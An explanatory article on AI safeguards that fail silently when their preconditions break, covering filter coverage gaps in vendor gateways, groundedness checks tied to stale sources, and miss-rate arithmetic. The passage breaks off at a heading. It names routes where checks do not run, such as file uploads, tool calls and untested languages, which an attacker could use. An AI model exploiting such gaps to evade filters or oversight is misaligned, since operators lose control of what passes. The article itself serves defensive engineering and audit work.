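# AI safeguards that fail silently when their deployment assumptions do not hold

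## What a safeguard assumes and why its failure can go unnoticed

Companies that run AI systems use safeguards, which are components or procedures meant to stop, flag or correct harmful behaviour or false statements. A safeguard may be a filter that blocks requests for help with a crime, a program that compares an answer with its source document, or a person who approves a payment before it goes out. Most safeguards work well only under certain conditions. A filter trained on English text may miss the same threat in another language, and a program that compares answers with an outdated document will approve outdated answers. In such cases the safeguard usually still returns a verdict that looks like any other. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a product launches in a new country, users start pasting in longer documents, or a developer swaps one model for another.

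The problem predates chatbots. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) noted that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" when their inputs change, whereas one would hope for well-designed software to give a warning. Their experiments used image classifiers. A safeguard built on machine learning has the same weakness, and its failures are harder to notice than most, because a harmful request that a safety filter misses goes through with the harmless ones, whereas somebody reads a translation program's bad translation.

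### Where checks sit

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points at which a check can scan for harmful content: the user's input, a tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Tool calls and responses matter for agents, which are models that act over many steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the input is the request, the tool calls include the agent's proposed transfer, the tool responses include the text of the invoice, and the output is the message telling the user the invoice has been paid. Harmful content can enter at any of these points, and a check at one point does not scan the others.

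Some checks sit inside the model. One example is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a probe on the model Claude Sonnet 4 that resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from a smaller Claude model. Developers also combine probes with separate models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a probe handles the clear cases and a language model, which uses more compute, judges those whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. A language model that developers have trained or prompted to judge whether a text or action is safe is called a guard model.

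Some checks require no judgment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends email and moves money. One rule caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day, and a program can enforce it by adding up the transfers. Another rule forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. This rule depends on a classifier that will sometimes be wrong, because deciding whether a text contains personal information requires interpreting its meaning.

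### Two ways to be wrong

Such a classifier makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful or false items that it passes. Its false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless or true items that it flags. Most classifiers give each item a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the system blocks the item. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms.

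Both rates can change considerably with the mix of traffic a classifier receives, and Ray defines them relative to a probability distribution over situations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, the researchers set thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A hospital or software company that installed the same classifier with the same threshold might see a higher or lower rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* includes the kind of traffic in the symbol for each error rate, so short and long inputs get separate figures.

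### The idea of a precondition

Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a precise notation for guarantees that hold only under certain conditions. P{Q}R means that if statement P, the precondition, is true before program Q starts, then statement R will be true when Q finishes. If P is false, the formula gives no information about the result.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explained the same idea using a courier service in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. In return, the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes the customer nothing, and likewise a routine whose precondition fails is "not bound to do anything". The courier might still deliver a six-kilogram package on time, but the customer has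 no grounds for counting on it.

A precondition of an AI safeguard is something that must be true of the input, the reference text, the model or the surroundings for the check's measured error rates to apply. Traffic is in scope if it meets the check's preconditions and out of scope otherwise. This contract is weaker than Hoare's, because even when all the preconditions hold, the check guarantees only an error rate, not a correct answer in each case. Ray gives a mathematical version, in which a procedure called conformal calibration can put a ceiling on the miss rate if the violations used for calibration are exchangeable with those the system meets in use. Roughly, this means that if someone shuffled the two sets together, no statistical test could identify which set each example came from. If that condition fails, the ceiling is no longer guaranteed.

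In Meyer's scheme, a violated precondition is the caller's fault, since the caller could have read the contract. People who deploy AI checks often have no such contract. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, gave one developer's framework a score of 10% for how clearly it outlined the assumptions on which its assurance measures depend. This is only one framework's score, and it concerns measures against dangerous models more than everyday filters, but it suggests that even documents written to explain safeguards can leave their assumptions unstated.

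### Loud and silent failure

Hoare's paper has a small example of the different ways a program can react to a broken precondition. Suppose a computer can represent only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a program asks it for 2 + 3. Under one convention, the operation has no result and the program never completes. Under a second, the machine returns 3, the largest number it has. Under a third, it wraps around from 3 to 0 and returns 1. Stopping is a loud failure, at least if the machine also gives a warning, because somebody will look into it. Returning 3 or 1 is a silent failure because the wrong answer looks like any other number, and the next step of the program will use it.

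In Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed, developers can turn on precondition monitoring so that a violation raises an exception and interrupts normal execution. With monitoring off, the preconditions have no effect on the running program. Most AI safeguards similarly run without checks on whether their assumptions hold. A guard model that receives text in a language it barely handles will generally still return "safe" or "unsafe", because those are its only outputs.

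A silent failure occurs when a check has stopped protecting but its output looks the same as when it works. The phrase has an older and nearly opposite sense in engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) uses it for a failure in which a system delivers no service at all, for example when it stops sending messages. The paper calls a failure that comes without a warning "unsignaled".

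*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a measurement as blind to a class of failure if its values during the failure are indistinguishable from its values in a healthy system, and no other signal reveals the difference. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on all the instruments in place as well as on the failure itself. Bajaj separates cases in which no available signal could expose the problem from those in which a suitable monitor exists but nobody has installed it.

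In mid-2026, for example, a Foundry operator could assign an agent a set of safeguards that included a groundedness control, which tests whether a source text supports an answer. The control would not run, because Foundry did not yet support it for agents, though it would still run on an ordinary model. Microsoft documents this gap. Its troubleshooting guide also has an entry for tool calls that go unscanned, but the symptom it lists is that harmful content passes through, which an operator can observe only after the safeguard has failed.

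Silent safeguard failures can have physical consequences. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.95 metres to stop with a safety margin. A hidden pallet cuts the clearance it can rely on to 0.8 metres, but an outdated map shows the aisle as open. A filter finds nothing malicious in the instruction "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid. Both checks pass, so the robot drives on. The review appeared under the name of STATE16, a company that Or heads.

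The frequency of silent failures is hard to establish. Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented incidents and found that 19 (53%) were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This percentage is a weak estimate of the overall rate because one independent researcher selected the cases, some of them had no relevant check that could have failed, and undiscovered failures could not be included.

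### What out-of-scope traffic does to the miss rate

The damage from a failed precondition is easy to calculate if one knows the right quantities. Let q be the share of harmful traffic that is out of scope for a check. Then:

overall miss rate = (1 − q) × miss rate in scope + q × miss rate out of scope

Suppose 10% of harmful requests are out of scope, and a filter misses 10% of harmful requests in scope and 90% out of scope. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. That is nearly double the rate the developer measured, and half of the misses come from the tenth of harmful requests that are out of scope. Halving the in-scope miss rate to 5% would only lower the overall rate to 13.5%, and eliminating in-scope misses entirely would still leave it at 9%.

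The quantity q is a share of harmful traffic, not of all traffic, so message volume alone is not enough to determine it. A language that accounts for 1% of a service's messages could account for 10% of the harmful ones, or for almost none.

Developers often use several checks because each one is imperfect. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this strategy, known as defence-in-depth, as combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does limited damage. But a second safeguard adds much less protection than it seems to if it depends on the same conditions as the first. Suppose two filters like the one above have the same scope, and their errors are independent within each kind of traffic. Together they miss 1% of in-scope requests (10% of 10%) and 81% of out-of-scope requests (90% of 90%). By the same formula,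 their overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 81%, or 9%. An operator who had tested the pair only in scope would expect 1%.

### Why a dashboard does not show it

An operator who relies on the standard monitoring tools is unlikely to notice when a filter's miss rate nearly doubles. Microsoft's Risks & Safety dashboard for its content filters shows how many requests the filter blocked, the block rate over time, and the severity of what it flagged. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists metrics for requests, delays, errors and the number of times the guardrail intervened. Operators can detect a loud failure from the error counts, but neither list includes a miss rate. The filter's own records cannot supply one, because a miss is an item that the filter recorded as harmless.

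The block rate is a poor substitute for the miss rate. For example, suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 0.1% of them harmful, and its filter has a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The table shows what the operator would see as the miss rate rises.

| Overall miss rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
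| 10% | 100 | 900 | 4,995 | 0.590% |
| 18% | 180 | 820 | 4,995 | 0.582% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 4,995 | 0.500% |

When the miss rate rises from 10% to 18%, the block rate falls from about 0.590% to 0.582%. That is 80 fewer blocks a day out of 5,895, and if requests arrive independently, chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 77. An analyst could detect the drop over several weeks but would not know what caused it. A fall in harmful requests from 1,000 a day to about 911 would produce the same drop with no change in the filter. And if the false alarm rate rose from 0.500% to 0.508% at the same time as the miss rate, the block rate would stay about the same.

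In the last row, a filter that catches no harmful requests still blocks about 85% as many requests as a working one, because harmless requests are so numerous that false alarms make up most of the blocks. The block rate is more informative where harmful traffic is common, but for a general-purpose service, a steady block rate is weak evidence that the filter works.

### Ordinary errors and attacks

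A failed precondition differs from an ordinary error. If the filter above misses a threat in a short English message of the kind its developers tested, that miss is part of the 10% miss rate they measured, and the operator accepted that risk in choosing the filter. The 10% rate doesn't apply to messages outside the tested scope. A better classifier or a different threshold is the natural remedy for ordinary errors, but when a precondition fails, someone first has to discover the failure.

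It also differs from a deliberate attack, in which someone searches for inputs that the check will pass. In the formula, ordinary use sets q by accident, whereas an attacker who finds the gap can send everything through it and push the overall miss rate towards 90%. Ray shows that calibration on benign traffic does not carry over to an adversary who can rewrite the classifier's input. A figure that holds up under ordinary changes of use may therefore be a poor guide to performance under attack.

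In practice these categories overlap. Avižienis and colleagues point out that malicious and innocent events can exploit the same weakness in a system. One person may write to a chatbot in Swahili because it is their first language, and another because they have heard that the filter handles it badly. If they send the same words, the filter fails in the same way, and fixing the weakness protects against both. Operators can also break a precondition themselves through a decision that seemed sensible at the time, such as raising the maximum message length.

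A check's scope often lacks a sharp boundary, too. The accuracy of a filter tested on messages of up to 500 words may decline slowly over thousands of words, so any cut-off is partly a convention. A developer could therefore excuse every miss as out of scope after the fact. A fair rule is to count a precondition only if someone could have stated it, and tested an input against it, before learning whether the verdict was right.

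## Listing the preconditions of each check and the traffic it covers

An operator has to write down the preconditions of each check before working out which ones could fail. The first step is to trace every path by which text, files and actions enter or leave the system, and to mark which checks run on each path. The second is to write a short record for every check, stating what it is meant to guarantee and what must be true for that guarantee to hold. Neither step needs special tools, but someone has to read the vendors' documentation closely, because the important limits are often in a note beneath the feature list.

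### A bank's support assistant

A hypothetical bank in India launches an assistant that answers customers' questions in English. When a customer asks about the fee for a foreign transfer, the system searches a document store of fee schedules and policies and passes the best-matching passages to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The bank installs three checks. The input filter is a guard model that blocks abusive or criminal requests. The personal-data filter masks details such as account numbers. The groundedness check compares each answer with the retrieved passages and blocks any answer the passages do not support.

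Over the next year the bank expands the assistant three times. It opens the service to Hindi speakers, then lets customers upload long documents such as statements and complaint letters, and finally gives the assistant a tool that can refund fees to a customer's account. An employee must approve any refund above 5,000 rupees. Because the original three checks stay the same, nobody sees a reason to test them again.

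### Step 1: trace the paths

This is how the bank's map might look after the third expansion.

| Path | Checks that run | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Message the customer types | Input filter, personal-data filter | No gap on this path |
| File the customer uploads | None during the upload | The whole file, unless the application copies its text into a message |
| Passages from the document store | None | Whether the passages are correct and current |
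| Answer to the customer | Personal-data filter, groundedness check | Harmful content, since the guard model reads only inputs |
| Refund request sent to the tool | Employee approval above 5,000 rupees | Personal data, and all smaller refunds |
| The tool's reply | None | Everything in the reply |

Three of the six paths have no check, and the expansions added two of those three. The bank added features without extending the checks to cover them, but it never made a decision to leave the paths unchecked.

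The gaps around the refund tool are realistic. AWS documents that the personal-data filter in Bedrock Guardrails, the set of checks it sells with its Bedrock model service, evaluates only text. The filter doesn't block or mask personal data that a model writes into a tool call or that the tool returns. If the refund tool belongs to the bank, this may be harmless, since the tool needs the account number to issue the refund. If an outside payment company runs the tool, customers' details leave the bank unmasked while the filter works normally on the chat.

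Many companies put a gateway between their applications and the models so that all traffic passes through one set of checks. Coverage can still differ from route to route. *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation page for a gateway called AISIX, describes such differences. For chat messages, AISIX can scan both the request and the response. For image generation, speech and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), it scans only the request. It scans nothing on the routes that applications use to upload and download files, whatever guardrails the operator has attached, so a phrase that would be blocked in a chat message is not caught in an uploaded file.

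AISIX does not flag this gap. Its usage log has fields for guardrail evidence, but they stay empty for file traffic, which a hurried reader could take to mean that a guardrail checked the files and found nothing. Even a guardrail set to block anything it cannot check produces no warning on these routes. The documentation advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway. If the bank built its upload feature on this route without that screening, customers' documents would enter unchecked.

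Other gaps in AISIX depend on how the operator attached a guardrail:

- A guardrail attached to a model does not inspect calls to tools that the application reaches through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. If the bank connected its refund tool this way, its existing guardrails would not cover it. The bank would need a second attachment, or one that covers the whole environment.
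- Operators can combine several models into a group and let the gateway choose among them. A guardrail attached to one member runs when an application addresses that model directly. It does not run when the application addresses the group, even if the gateway then picks the same model.
- A guardrail with no attachment inspects nothing. This can happen when someone deletes the model to which it was attached. The dashboard then labels the guardrail "Not attached", and the gateway logs a single warning.

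The map should therefore name the route and the attachment for each check, since a guardrail's presence in the settings is little evidence that it covers a given route. The map also needs a date and a software version. On three kinds of route, AISIX used to scan the reasoning that models generate before an answer, as a side effect of how it read responses. A later version stopped doing this, so a forbidden term that appears only in the reasoning no longer blocks the response on those routes. A map that was correct for the old version would be wrong after the upgrade.

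A map can also overstate how much of a path a check reads. An AISIX operator can limit an input check to the messages after the model's last reply, so that one old match does not block the rest of a conversation, but the gateway still forwards the whole history to the model. When AISIX holds back a streamed answer for scanning, it does not scan well-formed pieces of a type it does not recognise, and it passes them on because rejecting them would cut off valid responses. Both choices are reasonable, but a map that only marks "input" or "output" as checked would not show these gaps.

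### A missing check that announces itself

Bedrock has similar gaps. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, guardrails apply to models that an application calls through the bedrock-runtime endpoint (a network address for requests). The bedrock-mantle endpoint does not support them, and neither do 17 models in the catalogue. Fifteen of these handle embeddings, search ranking, speech or video, but the other two, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5, are text models that a bank might well choose for a support assistant.

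An operator cannot tell from a model's type whether it supports guardrails. TwelveLabs' video model Pegasus v1.2 supports them, but Pegasus v1.5 does not, so an upgrade that looks routine can remove a safeguard.

A request that specifies both a guardrail and one of these 17 models fails with the message "Guardrail is not supported with the chosen model". The same request succeeds if the developer leaves the guardrail out. With the guardrail included, the bank's assistant would answer nobody until someone fixed the problem.

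If Bedrock instead accepted the request, ignored the guardrail and returned the model's answer, the application would receive the same kind of response as when a working guardrail finds nothing wrong. The bank could run unprotected for months. Because Bedrock returns an error, the engineer who switches the assistant to GPT 5.5 learns of the gap on the first test request, probably before any customer has used the new version. The engineer can see the cause in the error message and reverse the change.

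The error helps only while the request includes the guardrail. An engineer under pressure to restore the service could clear the error by deleting the guardrail settings, and the failure would then be silent. The bank can guard against this by having its own code reject any request without a guardrail. AWS simply lists guardrails as unsupported on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, so an operator who uses it should test what happens to a request that names one.

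AWS also offers the ApplyGuardrail operation, which evaluates whatever content the application sends it and works with any model. Using it removes the precondition about the model but adds the precondition that the bank's code calls it everywhere text needs checking.

### Step 2: write a record for each check

A path with a check on it may still be unprotected if the check's preconditions do not hold there. The record for each check should include what the check is supposed to guarantee, what evidence supports that guarantee, and under which preconditions the evidence applies. For each precondition, it should also include how someone could observe whether it holds and who is responsible for it.

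*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots that work around people, offers a good template for the last three. It lists what operators should specify for each condition they monitor: the assumption, the signal that shows whether it holds and how often that signal updates, the threshold at which the assumption counts as lost, the response and its deadline, and the authority who must confirm or resolve the event. According to the framework, a label such as "indoor operation" is too broad to serve as a boundary because it omits variables that affect risk. "Customer support" is also too broad, since it could include questions in Hindi, hundred-page uploads and refunds, none of which the bank had in mind when it tested its checks.

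Some preconditions will be in the vendor's documentation. Others have to be inferred from the description of the data on which the developer trained and tested the check. If the developer used single English messages of under 500 words, then each of those three properties is a possible precondition, even if no document lists it as a requirement. The format of the text, its date and the kinds of harm in the data are also worth recording. Where the description omits a property, the record should read "unknown", because a reader may take a blank to mean that no limit exists.

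Every check depends on more conditions than anyone could list, including a working power supply, so the list needs a cut-off. A sensible one is to include only conditions that an ordinary change of use could break and whose failure would probably alter the error rates. The rest can go on a separate list of things the operator takes on trust. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives such a list in its example of a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. The list covers elements that the safety argument relies on but RobotCorp does not vouch for, including the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied, the wider network and the company's corporate functions. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it and leaves the supplier to vouch for the model.

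Here is a record for the bank's groundedness check. It assumes the bank uses the Classic tier, the older of two versions of the check in Bedrock. The limits on language and conversation come from AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* and *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. The bank's test is invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Check | Contextual grounding check, Classic tier |
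| Promise | Blocks answers that the source text does not support |
| Outside the promise | Whether the source text is true |
| Evidence | Before launch, staff labelled 500 answers in English; the check missed 8% of the unsupported ones |
| Owner of the record | Head of customer support |

| Precondition | How to observe it | Owner | After the expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source text is current | Compare its version with the latest fee schedule | Document team | Unknown |
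| The question, source and answer are in English | Identify the language of each | Product team | Broken for Hindi speakers |
| The customer asks one question and gets one answer | Count the turns in each conversation | Product team | Broken since launch |
| The source text is at most two pages, as in the test | Measure its length | Engineering | Broken for long uploads |
| The tier, threshold and language model match the test | Compare the settings at every release | Engineering | Holds |

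Filling in the record exposes a problem that existed before all three expansions. The grounding check supports summarising, paraphrasing and answering questions, but its Classic tier does not support conversation. A support assistant holds conversations, so some of its traffic was out of scope from the first day. This failure may be noticeable, because it can cause false alarms, and people who keep getting blocked answers tend to complain. AWS recommends the newer Standard tier to customers who find that strict grounding blocks too many valid responses because their applications discuss the source instead of restating it.

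The failure of the language precondition was harder to notice. Classic supports only English, French and Spanish, so the obvious remedy is to move to Standard, which supports many more languages and also handles conversation. Before switching, the bank would have to test its threshold again, since a threshold tuned for one tier may not suit the other. It would also have to check that its region has Standard grounding checks. AWS offers them in eleven regions but not in Mumbai, although Mumbai supports the tiers for other kinds of check. A request for the Standard grounding check from Mumbai fails with a validation error.

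That is another loud failure, and the bank might again be tempted to silence it, this time by upgrading its other checks to Standard and leaving the groundedness check on Classic. This would remove the error, but the groundedness check would continue to judge answers in Hindi, which it does not support. Someone who consulted the record when making this decision would at least see which precondition it violates.

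The record has an owner column because the people who break a precondition often don't run the check. In this example, the product team chose to launch in Hindi, the document team decides when to replace an old fee schedule, and the engineers control the settings. The head of customer support owns the record but makes none of these decisions, so the record is useful only if each team knows which lines depend on its decisions.

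### A catalogue of common checks

The table is a starting point for recording ten other kinds of check, with one typical precondition for each. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal or harmful files. Watermark detection looks for a hidden statistical pattern that some AI developers build into their models' output. A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can act without affecting real systems.

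| Check | What it assumes | What breaks the assumption | What the failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness check | The reference is correct, current and complete | An old fee schedule stays in the document store | "Supported", for an answer that is false |
| Language-specific classifier | The text is in a language its developers tested | A launch in a new country, or Hindi typed in Latin letters | "Harmless", with an ordinary score |
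| Guard model | The text resembles its training data in length, format and type of harm | Long uploads, or a new product with new risks | "Safe" |
| Probe | The monitored model is the one on which its developers trained the probe | A model update or further training | A score in the usual range |
| Single-message filter | Any harm is visible within one message | A request spread over several turns | Every message passes |
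| Personal-data filter | The data appears in text that the filter scans, in a form it recognises | A model puts the data into a tool call | No personal data found |
| Hash matching | The file is a copy, or a near copy, of one on the list | A new file, or an old one after heavy editing | No match |
| Watermark detection | The model added a watermark, and it survived later editing | A model without watermarks, a translation or a paraphrase | No watermark, as with human writing |
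| Sandbox | The environment has no route to real systems | A mistake in the network settings | The test runs normally |
| Human approval | The reviewer has the time, information and attention to judge | More requests, or summaries that omit details | "Approved" |

When most of these checks fail, they give the same result as when there is nothing to find. A hash-matching system reports "no match" for both a holiday photograph and a newly made illegal image, though only the photograph is harmless. The groundedness check and the human reviewer are exceptions because, when they fail, they endorse something they should have rejected. This may do more damage, since an employee who sees that a colleague has approved a refund has less reason to check it again.

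The preconditions also differ in how easily an operator can observe them. A program can measure the length of every message and can usually identify its language. A model's version changes only at a release, so the operator only needs to check it then, provided the supplier announces its updates. Logs don't record whether a reviewer was paying attention, or whether a harmless-looking message belongs to a harmful series. For those preconditions, the "how to observe it" entry will have to name a test instead of a measurement, and the record should show how often somebody runs it.

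### Assumptions in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear energy have long used them, and AI developers have begun to write them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, where scope means the conditions in which the case holds. A precondition record is in effect a small safety case for one component.

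The full-size version can turn assumptions into claims that a reviewer may attack one by one. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, outline an argument that a chatbot's safeguards keep the risk of large-scale misuse below a threshold. The argument depends on tests in which a hired team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards. Four of its numbered claims spell out what those tests take for granted:

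- The test requests are representative of what users would ask for.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in deployment.
- The developer keeps the safeguards in place, and they remain effective, for as long as the system is in use.

The paper is about deliberate misuse, but an operator could apply the same four claims to almost any check. The bank's groundedness check fails the first claim as soon as Hindi speakers start using the service. The fourth is easy to overlook because it concerns the future, and no test before launch can establish it. Clymer and colleagues therefore forecast risk one month ahead and require the developer to be able to correct a problem within that month. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real developer would need.

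Published safety cases do not always state their scope clearly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on six reviewers who spent about a day a week for three months on a Google DeepMind safety case. The case argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in this claim was the language model alone or also included its tools, memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant deployment within Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

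DeepMind's case extends to "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but the reviewers found no measurable criteria behind that limit. Such criteria matter more than usual here because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, and developers want to improve many of the underlying skills to make better products. The reviewers ask for explicit validity boundaries, covering the model version, the deployment and the model's capabilities, and for a list of events that trigger a new assessment. Without these, they warn, a well-built safety case "degrades silently as the system and its environment evolve".

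The reviewers had only limited contact with DeepMind, which may have answers in unpublished documents. They could not determine whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it purely as research. They also praised the case as more explicit than most public justifications, so the gaps they found are probably not the worst in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave only 50% on this criterion even to a developer that acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions, because the developer did not say what they were.

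### Official requirements

In the United States, the main guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that organisations understand and document "assumptions and related limitations" about a system's purposes, uses and risks. The *Measure* chapter of the accompanying playbook adds that a system's operators should demonstrate that it is valid and reliable, and document "limitations of the generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed".

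The playbook turns this into suggested actions that would produce something close to a precondition record. It suggests that organisations define the conditions under which they will validate the system, document how the test setting differs from the place of use, and log the input and the system's configuration whenever someone tries to use the system outside its range of validity. Such logging works only if the system can recognise the attempt. The bank's assistant could do so for a long document, but not for an out-of-date fee schedule unless someone had recorded the version.

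This wording may change because NIST is revising the 2023 version 1.0 of the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The passages on validity don't deal with these topics, but organisations that cite those passages should check the new edition when it appears.

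The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025, is more specific. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

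Measure 7.2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, requires each of these companies to write a report for the EU's AI Office justifying its judgment that the model's risks are acceptable. The report must state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold". Measure 7.3 requires the company to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems, and to describe the limitations of its safety measures.

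Under Measure 7.6 of the code, a company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been seriously weakened. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, the model gaining access to additional tools, and a material change in how people use it. If the company is changing the model, it must finish updating the report before the new version goes on the market. It must generally also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is about to replace it.

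Two of those triggers match what the bank did when it gave its assistant a new tool and opened it to new users, but these duties fall on the company that supplies the model. One bank's launch in Hindi is unlikely to count as a material change in the use of a model with millions of users. The supplier could therefore comply fully with the code without examining the bank's checks, so the bank has to keep its own record of them.

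## Factuality checks that depend on a reference text

Language models sometimes produce statements that their source material does not support, known as hallucinations. To reduce these, many companies have the model answer from retrieved passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A groundedness check tests whether the passages support the answer. It has no access to facts outside those passages, so errors in the passages can make its verdict wrong.

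### From an answer to a verdict

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a groundedness check called HallDetect that can run on a consumer graphics card. Suppose the bank's fee schedule sets a fee of 2% for foreign transfers, with a minimum of 300 rupees. The assistant tells a customer that the fee is 2%, that the minimum is 500 rupees and that the money will arrive within two days. HallDetect would process this answer in five steps:

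1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims. It copies the original wording, because a paraphrase might correct an error before the check could find it.
2. A program divides the source into passages of several sizes: the whole document, then halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, for at most 31 passages. A short passage can isolate one contradicting sentence, while a long one can capture support that is spread over several sentences.
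3. A smaller model compares every claim with every passage. It estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim (meaning that the claim follows from it), that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. The claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, even if these come from different passages.
4. The program combines the scores. With n claims, it multiplies their scores, takes the nth root and subtracts the result from 1. If any claim scores zero or less, the total is automatically 1.
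5. The check flags the answer if the total exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5.

With invented probabilities, the example might come out like this:

| Claim | Fee schedule | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is 2% | 2% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| The minimum is 500 rupees | 300 rupees | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.93 |
| The money arrives within two days | Not covered | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

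The wrong minimum is enough to flag the answer. Without it, the other two claims would give a total of 1 − √(0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.90, so HallDetect would still flag the invented delivery time. But if that delivery time appeared alongside nine claims that scored 0.95 each, the total would be about 0.40 and the answer would pass. More unsupported details could therefore pass the check if an assistant starts writing longer answers.

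Factuality checks also differ in whether a high score is good or bad. In HallDetect, a high total means a probable hallucination, although the paper's ethics section describes a high score as a sign of consistency. In AWS's Bedrock, a high grounding score means the answer is well supported, and Bedrock blocks answers that score below the threshold. A developer who swapped one check for the other without reversing the comparison would block well-supported answers and let probable hallucinations through.

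Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on news summaries that people had labelled. It caught 96% to 100% of the summaries with hallucinations, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but 36% to 42% of its flags were wrong. When the researchers gave the entailment model the whole article and summary at once, it caught 52%, but only 17% of its flags were wrong. They compared HallDetect only with other methods that need little computation, and the language models it used date from 2024.

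A larger model can also flag too much. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people marked the hallucinations. Averaged over three tasks, the model caught 95% of the faulty texts when asked directly, but 52% of its flags were wrong. Checking claim by claim reduced the share of wrong flags to 47%. Having the model first turn the source into a database reduced it to 38%, but the check then caught only 89% of the faulty texts.

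### A grounded answer can be false

In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for a check in its Azure cloud service, a customer asks, "What is the current interest rate?" The assistant answers 5%, but the source text is "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The check flags the answer, and an optional correction feature changes it to "The interest rate is 4.5%."

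The correction is right if the rate is still 4.5%, but if the rate has risen to 5% since July 2024, the check has replaced a true answer with a false one. The correction also drops the date, which was the customer's only clue that the figure might be old.

The opposite case is harder to notice. If the rate has risen to 5% and the assistant copies 4.5% from the source, the false answer passes the check because the source fully supports it. The table shows all four combinations.

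| Rate today | Assistant's answer | Check's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 4.5% | Grounded | A true answer passes |
| 4.5% | 5% | Ungrounded | The check corrects a false answer |
| 5% | 5% | Ungrounded | The check replaces a true answer with a false one |
| 5% | 4.5% | Grounded | A false answer passes |

The check never receives today's rate, so the rate can't affect its verdict. When the rate changes, the check's scores for these two answers stay the same, but both error rates on them go from 0% to 100%.

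A source can also be wrong from the start. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, advised eating at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a satirical article in The Onion that a geological software company had republished on its website. Google explained that hardly any web pages seriously addressed the question of eating rocks. A groundedness check against the article would have passed the summary, because the article supported it.

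### What has to be true of the reference

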